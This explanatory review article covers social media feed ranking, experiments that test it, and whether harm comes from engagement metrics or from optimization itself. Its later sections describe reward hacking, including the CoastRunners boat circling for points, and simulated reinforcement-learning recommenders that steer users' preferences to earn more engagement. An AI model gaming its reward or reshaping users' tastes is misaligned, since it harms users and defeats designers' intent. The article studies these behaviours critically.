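# Feed-ranking experiments and the causes of harm from social media recommenders

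## How a feed is ranked and what an experiment on it can show

Feed ranking is how a social media platform automatically chooses and orders the posts each user sees. A person who opens Facebook, Instagram, X or TikTok will read only a fraction of the posts available, so the platform's software scores each candidate post and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. The practice spread during the 2010s. In 2010, Facebook used a hand-written formula, EdgeRank, which favoured recent items from people the user had interacted with. Twitter (now X) ran an almost purely chronological feed until 2016. Platforms have since replaced such rules with machine learning, which uses records of past behaviour to estimate what each user will do with each post. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation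 Algorithms*.

Critics blame ranking for angrier politics, the spread of false claims, low mood and time that users later regret spending, but they disagree about which part of ranking causes the harm. Some blame the signal that platforms chose to maximize, which is mostly engagement (likes, comments, shares, time spent and other recorded actions). Others expect harm from optimizing hard for any signal, even a well-chosen one. Sceptics of both positions think that ranking matters less than whom people follow and what they look for. Depending on the cause, a platform could change the signal, rank less aggressively, or leave ranking alone and work on something else.

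Platforms can test at least part of this dispute by changing the ranking for some users and leaving it as it is for others. But these experiments vary different things, so a result from one kind of test can seem to support a claim that only another kind could establish.

### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) is Facebook's own account of how it ranks a feed. The system first gathers everything that the user's friends, groups and pages have shared since the last login, along with older posts that the user has not yet seen and posts that have since started a conversation among friends. That comes to more than a thousand posts per person. After checks for harmful content, a lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger neural networks then predict how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, commenting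 on or sharing each remaining post. The system combines these predictions into one score per post and sorts by it. A last pass breaks up runs of similar items, such as several videos in a row.

The "For You" feed on X goes through the same steps in the same order, but starts from a wider pool of posts. According to the description that accompanies its published code (X, 2026), the pool combines recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. The model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, including liking it, replying to it, blocking its author and reporting it.

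On both platforms the arithmetic at the centre is a weighted sum:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability that this user takes it)

The platform gives positive weights to actions it wants to encourage and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. The predictions are the technically demanding part, and Narayanan summarizes them as estimates based on how similar users have engaged with similar posts. They are also rough. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

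The *objective* is the quantity the system is built to maximize, here the score. A *metric* is a measured signal that goes into the score, such as comments or watch time. *Optimization* means selecting posts to raise the objective, whichever metrics the score uses.

Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher who had earlier worked at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that platform managers ultimately track goals for whole users rather than single likes (Eckles, 2021, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*). These goals include how many days users log in, how much advertising revenue they bring in, and how they answer surveys. No system can search directly for the ordering that best serves those goals, because even 100 posts can be arranged in more than 10<sup>156</sup> orders. The platform therefore scores posts one at a time and uses experiments to find weights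 that improve these user-level measures. For example, it might look for the weights that most increase a measure of worthwhile interaction without reducing revenue.

A metric therefore enters twice, once as the actions in the formula and once as the yardstick for setting the weights. An outsider who has the code may see neither. When Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, the weights were not in it, because the company adjusted them too often to keep them there; it published them separately, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

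### One optimizer, two metrics

An invented example shows how much the weights affect the ranking. Suppose a user has three candidate posts: a friend's holiday photo, a recipe and a complaint about the mayor. The model has estimated how likely she is to like each post and how likely she is to comment on it.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if only likes count | Score if a like counts 1 and a comment 30 |
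|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Recipe | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Complaint about the mayor | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 + 1.50 = 1.58 |

If only likes count, the photo comes first and the complaint last. With a weight of 30 on comments, the complaint ranks first by a wide margin, even though the user, the predictions and the sorting rule are the same. The complaint overtakes the photo as soon as a comment counts more than three times as much as a like. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of reporting on leaked documents, Facebook at one time gave a comment 15 to 30 points and a like one.

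Negative weights can undo the result. Suppose the model also predicts a 2% chance that the user will hide the complaint and no chance that she will hide the others, and a hide has a weight of −60. The complaint then loses 1.2 points, which lowers its score to 0.38 and puts it last again. Whether a feed of this kind favours quarrels therefore depends on details such as the weights and predicted probabilities, which general arguments about "the algorithm" leave out.

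In 2012, YouTube changed what its ranking optimized for. It had ranked videos by the chance of a click, and creators had responded with lurid thumbnails. It switched to ranking them by expected watch time.

### Three comparisons and what each can support

The most common test replaces the ranked feed with a newest-first feed for some users. If those users end up better off, the platform's ranking as a whole harmed them relative to a newest-first feed. The test cannot show whether the engagement metric or optimization caused the harm, because the switch removes both, and people who blame either one would have predicted the same result. If the measured outcome doesn't change, that is some evidence against both explanations for that outcome, and some evidence that users and their networks matter more.

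Eckles describes a leaked 2018 Facebook analysis in which users without ranking saw far more spam and other content that Facebook's measures flagged as probably bad, and hid many more posts. They also spent more time on Facebook and brought in more revenue, so Eckles concludes that the normal ranking was not simply maximizing time spent or revenue in the short run. He treats the analysis as preliminary, and some effects might have reversed as people dropped contacts or visited less. Even at face value, the results show the effect of removing Facebook's entire ranking system, including the parts that keep spam out of view.

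When an experiment gives both groups an optimized feed and varies only the target metric, a difference in outcomes is evidence about the choice of metric. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook randomly assigned more than a million Americans to a feed that ranked "hard news" from established outlets higher. A preliminary analysis cited by Eckles found that they learned more about politics, changed some policy preferences and voted more. The modified ranking affected only a small share of posts, so if the analysis holds up, fairly modest changes of target can matter. The experiment does not show how either feed compares with an unranked one.

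A null result is harder to interpret in this design. The two metrics may do equal harm or no harm, and researchers can distinguish these cases only by adding a third group with an unranked feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this kind of three-way comparison for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, using an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed and a simulated feed ordered by what users said they wanted to see. Platforms also have abundant likes but survey answers from only a few users, so a system that ranks by survey answers may predict its target less accurately. The experiment would then have changed the metric and weakened the optimization at the same time.

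**Comparing weaker with stronger optimization of one metric** bears most directly on the claim that optimization itself does harm. The experimenter keeps the weights fixed and varies how closely the feed's order follows the score, for example by adding random noise before sorting. (Eckles notes that platforms already add a little noise to get more varied data for training their models.) Suppose we use the scores with comments at 30, and each post's chance of coming first is proportional to e<sup>β × score</sup>, where β sets the strength of optimization. At β = 0 the score has no influence, and the complaint about the mayor comes first a third of the time. It comes first 61% of the time at β = 1 and 94% at β = 3.

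If harm grows with β, the experiment shows only that optimizing that particular metric more strongly does more harm. To show that optimization in general causes harm, a researcher would have to find the same pattern for several metrics, including some that users endorse. The closest example in Eckles's testimony is a Spotify experiment unrelated to politics. Some listeners got podcast recommendations based on what they had played, and others got recommendations based only on their demographics. The first group, whose recommendations were more personalized, listened to somewhat more podcasts, from a narrower range of categories. The experiment varied how much information about each listener the system used, which is only a proxy for how strongly it optimized.

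### Why a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline

Much of the evidence comes from the first comparison, so the results depend heavily on what the unranked feed is like. Researchers often express the difference as amplification, the extra reach that a post gets from ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* defines amplification relative to reach under "some other neutral baseline". The baseline is usually a chronological feed, which is not neutral.

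One reason is that the switch changes the pool of posts as well as their order. A user who leaves the For You feed on X for a feed of followed accounts no longer sees any posts from strangers. The new feed also doesn't demote posts that she would probably block or report. If she then feels calmer, the cause might be the absence of strangers' posts and not the new order. On Facebook, the designers of a chronological feed would first have to decide whether to include posts from groups, and whether a friend's comment on somebody else's photo counts as a new item.

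The order of posts has an effect of its own. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's front-page feed, each with ten posts, and asked them to choose up to three they would like to read more about. They rotated the same ten posts so that each appeared near the top for some participants and near the bottom for others. Moving a post from the top to sixth to tenth place cut the odds that people would choose it by about 40%. It did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the post was, and few participants named position as a reason for their choice. Viewing a static screenshot differs greatly from everyday use of a feed, but the experiment isolates the effect of ordering from that of selection, which a switch to a chronological feed does not do.

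A feed sorted by time also gives more space to people who post a lot. If someone follows 50 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 50 times a day, half of her feed will come from that one account. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, add that such a feed has no defence against spam and can contain more content that comes close to breaking the rules. Facebook (2021) has also argued that frequent posters can bury posts from a user's closest contacts, though the company has an interest in defending its ranking.

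Earlier ranking also affects the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so over time the ranked feed helps to fill the chronological one. People also react to what a feed shows them. Eckles imagines a user with a relative who posts constantly about politics and occasionally about family and fishing. Ranking might hide most of the politics, which looks like a filter bubble. Under a chronological feed, the user might see all of it for a week, then unfollow the relative and end up with less exposure to opposing views than before. A trial that runs for months could detect this, but a comparison of the two feeds at a single moment would miss it.

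Some services have hardly any usable chronological baseline. Stray and colleagues observe that a list of every new upload to YouTube or Spotify, newest first, would be useless. For Twitter they quote a workable measure, the amplification ratio, which divides the reach of a set of tweets among users with the ranked feed by its reach among users with the chronological one. But any such ratio depends on the baseline. Suppose a post reaches 30% of users under ranking, 20% under a chronological feed and 40% under a plain list of the most popular posts. The ratio is 1.5 against the chronological feed, which means ranking amplified the post, but 0.75 against the popularity list, which means ranking reduced its reach.

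### What counts as harm, and how researchers measure it

Harm can mean at least five things in this literature, and a feed may do one without the others.

- The content shown: how angry, partisan, hostile or false the posts are, as judged by readers or by a language model.
- Attitudes: how users feel about political opponents, or what they believe, after some time with the feed.
- Well-being: reported mood, anxiety or satisfaction with life.
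- Satisfaction with the feed, including whether users say that they want to see such posts. This is their *stated preference*, which may differ from what they click on.
- The conduct of those who post, who may write differently when a different kind of post gets attention.

Researchers usually measure attitudes towards political parties with a feeling thermometer. Respondents rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. The gap between a person's rating of their own party and their rating of the other is called affective polarization. A person who gives 80 to her own party and 25 to the other has a gap of 55 points.

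Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. If thermometer ratings have an SD of 20 points, a change of 2 points is 0.1 SD. For answers that follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves the average person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile. Effects of the same size in SD can still differ in importance. Milli and colleagues found 0.24 SD more hostility towards political opponents in the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected than in the chronological ones. A 0.24 SD change in people's lasting attitudes, rather than in the tweets they were shown, would be a much more serious finding.

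Researchers usually rely on random assignment to attribute any such difference to the feed. People who choose a chronological feed probably differ from those who don't in their politics and in how much they use the platform. Random assignment balances those differences on average, so what remains at the end is the effect of the feed plus some noise. Instead of assigning feeds, Milli and colleagues compared them within each person, by having 806 participants rate tweets from both of their own timelines in mixed order. This design is good at showing what ranking selects at a given moment, but it cannot show how months of using the feed affect a person.

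Participants in a randomized trial do not always keep the feed they were given. Most analysts therefore report the *intention-to-treat* effect, which compares everyone assigned to one feed with everyone assigned to the other, whichever feed they ended up using. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a chronological feed and 400 of them immediately switch back to the ranked one. If the new feed shifts the 600 who stay by 5 points and does nothing for the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. Comparing only the 600 with the other group would reintroduce the selection bias that randomization removed, because people who dislike the new feed are the most likely to leave it. Dividing 3 by the share who stayed, 0.6, recovers the 5-point effect, provided that the assignment affected people only through the feed they used.

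A trial's size limits how small an effect it can detect. With 1,000 people in each group and one measurement per person, a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well) extends about 0.09 SD to either side of the estimate. With 10,000 in each group, it extends about 0.03 SD. If the estimate were exactly zero, a true effect of 0.05 SD in either direction would still be quite possible in the smaller trial but unlikely in the larger one.

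## The view that harm comes from the choice of engagement as the metric

People who blame the engagement metric, rather than ranking itself, argue that engagement records what people do on impulse, which may differ from what they would choose if they stopped to think. A system that learns from impulsive behavior will show users more of whatever triggers it. If hostile posts trigger it especially well, users get an angrier feed than they want, even if nobody at the company intended that.

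### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turned this complaint into a formal model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They set the profit motive aside by assuming that the platform only wants to make its users happy. But the platform cannot observe happiness, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of it. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest emptied it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

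Each user in the model has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- *v* is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one post takes.
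- *q* is the chance, after each post, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post leaves the user better off by v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as each post happens to appeal to system 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each post costs the user W, because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the two phases gives:

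expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if the expected utility is negative.

The term with p adds to session length and subtracts from utility, so more moreish content keeps users longer and leaves them worse off. Suppose that W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and that the platform tries out more and more moreish content:

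| Moreishness (p) | Session length in posts | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions grow from 10 posts to 14, and the platform would count every step as an improvement until the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, session length peaks where utility reaches zero. In this example, that happens at p = 5/6, with sessions of 15 posts.

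Utility can also rise when sessions lengthen. If the platform found better posts instead, raising q to 0.92 and v to 1.52 while p stayed at 0, sessions would lengthen to 12.5 posts and utility would rise from 5 to 6.5. But the original content with p at about 0.71 also produces sessions of 12.5 posts, with a utility of only 2.5, so the platform cannot tell from session length alone which of the two it has brought about.

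In practice, value and moreishness may rise together. Suppose that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Utility then peaks at p = 0.5, where sessions last 11 posts and utility is 6. Sessions keep growing until p is about 0.9, when they last between 18 and 19 posts and the user gains nothing. Pursuing engagement therefore helps this user up to a point, and pursuing it further removes the gain. People who blame optimization itself could cite this example too, since the harm begins only when the platform optimizes hard. But a platform that could maximize utility directly would stop at p = 0.5 however hard it optimized, so within the model the harm comes from the choice of metric.

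The model shows that this kind of harm is possible but gives little indication of how common it is. That depends on whether a platform's content is more like crisps or like salad, the paper's example of a food a host can safely refill. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. Users who overestimate it would keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off, so this assumption may be too optimistic.

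Real platforms also care about revenue. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models platforms that compete on unequal terms for users, some of whom ignore the harm that content does to them. In the model, harmful content raises engagement, so platforms have a reason to amplify it, and the best outcome for users never arises. Competition doesn't reliably fix this, because when users leave the dominant platform, both they and those who stay can see more harmful content.

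### Snap decisions and the in-group

If impulse misleads a ranking system, signals that people give quickly should mislead it more than signals they give slowly. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this with prejudice, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list recommended by strangers, and randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a race and gender. Participants who had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For participants who had 15 minutes and a slower clock, the gap was 1.4 points.

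The researchers then trained one recommender on each set of choices. The recommender trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the other ranked them about one place higher. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the participants' choices showed no clear bias in either condition, yet the recommender trained on hurried choices again had the larger gap (3.3 places against 1.9). Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages over many similar choices, which removes noise, so even a slight bias can determine the order.

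They also looked for this pattern on Facebook, where 662 US users shared their screens with an interviewer and rated how much they wanted to see each personal post among the first 60 items in their feed. Among posts that users wanted equally, those from friends of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher. Facebook's "People You May Know" feature, which suggests new friends, had no such detectable gap, and users say they think harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to. A smaller audit in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, had similar results.

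For 104 of the US users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts that each person had reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race wrote:

- 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see;
- 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed;
- 59.9% of the ten posts that users had most recently interacted with.

The feed falls between what users said and what they did, as one would expect if it learned largely from behaviour. Ordering these posts by stated preference would have changed the top ten by a little over half a post per user. This shift is modest, and it was estimated by comparison, since nobody's feed changed. Users rated only posts that Facebook had already put in the top 60. Some may also have hidden a preference for their own race from the interviewer, although none of the 50 participants the team asked about the study's purpose mentioned race.

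### Whether hostile posts earn more engagement

Using engagement as the metric can explain angrier politics only if hostile posts draw more engagement than other posts. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden analysed 2.7 million posts by US news outlets and members of Congress on Facebook and Twitter. They counted words that refer to the other political side, such as politicians' names and labels like "far-right". Each additional such word was associated with 67% higher odds of a share. This association was almost five times as strong as the one for negative emotion words. On Facebook, words about the other side also predicted "angry" reactions, while words about one's own side predicted "love".

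These figures are weaker evidence than they look, partly because a mention of an opponent need not be hostile. One of the most shared posts in the data was a liberal outlet's announcement of President Trump's impeachment, which counts as out-group language but was also major news. The share counts also come from platforms that rank by engagement, where a post that does well early reaches more people who might share it. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* that most research in this area is correlational. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* that warmth towards one's own side, like hostility, can spread.

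A field experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their desktop use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments, without notice, for a randomly chosen half of them. It hid any text that a classifier predicted more than three in ten readers would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make people leave a discussion.

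Over six weeks the extension hid about 7% of the content the platforms tried to show, and the average toxicity of what remained was 73% lower. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and Facebook served 27% fewer adverts. Time on Twitter did not change significantly. Participants spent 1.8 minutes more a day on related sites where the extension hid nothing, mostly other social media. The posts and comments they wrote were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

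Toxic content holds people's attention, and a platform that hides it may lose some of their time to rivals. A system that maximizes engagement would tend to favour such content unless another part of the ranking counteracted this. The experiment does not show how much toxic content ranking adds to the feed, because the extension hid toxic posts regardless of how they had got there.

Lower engagement also does not show that the participants were better off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. The researchers then asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts. There were signs that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked it. Profanity made no significant difference to the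 amount, and participants found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues noted in their 2025 abstract that engagement and welfare need not align, but omitted this point when they revised the abstract in May 2026.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a more awkward result for this view: filtering out toxic content made participants' mental health worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share of people above a screening cutoff for moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that participants may have felt lonelier, or thought less well of their own morals compared with other people's. If the result holds up, making a feed less toxic may not make it less harmful.

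### What platforms use besides engagement

Platforms already mix signals other than engagement into their rankings. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed the results in a preprint, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They drew on public and leaked documents and on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement improves *retention* (how many users keep coming back), but concluded that adding other signals can improve it further.

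One such signal is a quality rating, which scores a post for something like clickbait or spam regardless of who is looking at it. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. In both cases, using quality ratings reduced engagement only slightly and temporarily, though the figures come from the companies themselves and cover only two changes.

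The two-system model fits this pattern. System 1 can keep a user scrolling, but system 2 decides whether she later returns to the app. Retention is therefore a better guide than session length to what users value. It is still crude, because users in the model return as long as a visit has any value to them. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, which may be too short for disappointed users to stop using the app.

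Surveys come closer than engagement to measuring users' stated preferences. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they asked users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and used the answers in ranking. The platforms train models to predict how users who weren't surveyed would answer, but these predictions are poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the model accounts for about 4% of the variation in the real answers.

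Even weak predictions can improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it tried predicting which posts users would dislike, partly from clicks on the X in a post's corner. Survey ratings of whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models also predicted long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

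The review gives much less support to the idea that a better metric changes how people feel or what they think. Ranking changes often affect what users report seeing, but their effects on well-being, polarization and other broad outcomes are typically below 0.05 SD after one to six months, which is too small for most experiments to detect.

### What the view predicts, and an objection

If the choice of engagement as the metric causes the harm, ranking posts by something else should reduce it. Posts that users say they want should be less harmful than posts they merely click on. Signals that take some thought, such as survey answers, should also produce better feeds than quick ones, such as pausing over a post. Milli and colleagues' simulated Twitter timeline, ordered by stated preference, bears directly on these predictions. Facebook's 2018 move to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) is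 a weaker test, because it replaced some forms of engagement with others.

One objection is that people may sincerely want things that are bad for them or for others. A committed partisan could think carefully and still ask for posts that mock the other party. Someone with an eating disorder might say she wants more diet videos. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only system 2's preferences count, and their model leaves out effects on anyone but the user. Agan and colleagues accept that deliberate choices can be prejudiced too.

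A platform could respond by asking users a different question. Workshop participants found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different answers. But someone at the company has to choose the question, and that choice involves a view of what is harmful. According to former employees, Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

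## The view that harm comes from optimization whatever the metric

Some researchers conclude that a new metric only changes which harm a feed does. They argue that no platform can measure everything that matters about a feed, and that a system that strongly optimizes what it can measure will do so at the expense of the rest. Answers to a question such as "Is this post good for the world?" omit some of what matters, just as a count of comments does.

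The idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks in several countries had adopted monetary metrics as targets, and that in most cases the metric then lost its relationship with inflation. The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In machine learning, the measure is the target by design, because training a model means searching for the settings that most improve a measured quantity.

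### A goal that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal must end badly. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a system changes the world on her behalf. The system's goal mentions only some of those attributes. The main result needs four assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.
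- The goal never changes, and the system pursues it as far as the resources allow.
- Trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile. A big enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute that the goal omits can fall very low.

Under these conditions the person eventually ends up worse off than she started, and the further the omitted attribute can fall, the more she can lose. As long as any of that attribute remains, the system can give up some of it for a little more of what the goal includes, and it keeps doing so after the exchange is no longer worth it to her. A better algorithm does not help, because every way of reaching the maximum leads to the same kind of outcome.

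One of their examples is a recommender. Its designer values four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which stands in for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is measurable with some effort, so the metric is the sum of those two. Suppose that a chronological feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that the system then raises revenue and engagement quality together:

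| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Metric | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

Optimization increases value until the metric reaches 10. By 14 the whole gain is gone, and the last 1% increase in the metric lowers value by almost two points. A more wholesome metric can fail in the same way. Maximizing diversity and well-being instead would drive revenue and engagement quality to zero and also finish at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that optimizing any pair of attributes eventually led to a loss.

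With these numbers, though, a metric that covered three of the four attributes would do some good. Those three would settle at about 5.8 each and the fourth at zero, for a total of 17.3, which is better than the starting feed but short of the best possible 20. An incomplete metric therefore guarantees a loss only if the attribute it omits can get bad enough. The model doesn't establish how far ranking can lower well-being on a real platform, which is an empirical question.

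### People who write for the score

The model also leaves out the people who write the posts. They notice what ranks well and produce more of it, as YouTube's creators did with lurid thumbnails and as some political parties said they did after Facebook's 2018 change. A metric may track quality well while nobody is trying to raise it, but once it determines who gets an audience, posters have a reason to imitate the signs of quality, which is often easier than producing good posts.

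Signals that sound respectable can be gamed too. *CHASE* (2026), a study of how web content adapts to AI search engines, describes earlier work in which adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page substantially changed its visibility in the engines' answers. Readers may well prefer pages that cite evidence, but anyone can add a citation. Search is only an analogy for social feeds, but a feed that ranked posts by predicted survey answers would have a similar weakness, because the predictions must rely partly on features that other posters can copy.

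Writing posts to rank well does not have to make a feed worse. If the easiest way to rank well is to post something people value, posters who try to rank well will improve the feed. Platforms can also change the metric once imitation becomes common, as YouTube did.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

Many ranking systems score each post by predicting users' immediate response to it. Others use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which series of choices earns the most reward over time. Such a recommender can earn more reward by finding posts that users like or by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

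*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. The researchers also made users with certain tastes behave more predictably, so a recommender could earn more engagement by steering users towards those tastes. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with a long-horizon one trained by reinforcement learning.

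They then judged the items that users chose by two other standards, which were how much the users would have valued those items under their original preferences and how much they would have valued them under the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. Two further recommenders optimized for these standards as well as engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
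|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, broader goal | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, broader goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

When engagement was the only goal, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by leading users to items they would originally have found worthless. Switching from clicks to survey ratings would not remove this incentive, since a system could also raise its ratings over several months by making users less demanding.

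The last row of the table counts against the view that optimization itself causes the harm. With the broader goal, the long-horizon recommender stayed closer to users' original preferences than the short-sighted one did, so whether planning ahead made matters better or worse depended on the goal. This result is partly built in, because Carroll and colleagues scored the systems on the same terms they had trained them to maximize. They also chose a setting that rewarded steering users, and they point out that nobody had yet measured how much of this influence occurs in practice. The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, not that a platform has changed its users this way.

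In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) discuss recommenders as part of a broader argument that new harms can be expected as software becomes more "agentic". A system is more agentic, in their sense, the less its designers specify how it should do its task, the more directly it acts without human intervention, and the further ahead it plans. It is also more agentic the more goal-directed it is, meaning the more it acts as if built to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.

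Chan and colleagues connect goal-directedness with harm through *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not foresee. In the video game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximize its score left the race course and drove in circles, collecting points without finishing. They call reward hacking an instance of Goodhart's law and cite research in which it increased abruptly with larger models or longer training, because more capable systems are better at finding loopholes. This supports the idea that optimization pressure matters in itself, although the evidence does not come from social media feeds.

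Chan and colleagues are more cautious about recommenders. They report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already put reinforcement learning into live products, and they repeat the warning that such systems have an incentive to change what users prefer or believe. They worry most about delayed harms that spread through society, since no single recommendation looks dangerous. But they also say the evidence is mixed on whether social media worsens mental health, polarization and false news, and that many of the suspected harms do not involve systems trained to plan far ahead. They argue for caution because of the scale of these systems, noting that Facebook alone had almost three billion users. They also insist that describing software as agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who build and run it.

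### Does every metric end in harm?

The strong version of this view is that maximizing any metric ends in harm. The mathematics gives much more support to the weak version, which is that every metric needs limits and regular correction.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a score as an option's true value plus an error. They find that the effect of keeping only the highest-scoring options depends largely on how common extreme errors are.

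If the errors follow a bell curve, extreme ones are rare and strict selection usually still helps. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that the score gradually becomes less informative about differences among the top options, but the expected value of those options keeps rising. For example, if score and value have a correlation of 0.9 and the errors are unrelated to value, raising the cutoff by one point adds about 0.8 points of value, even when selection is already very strict.

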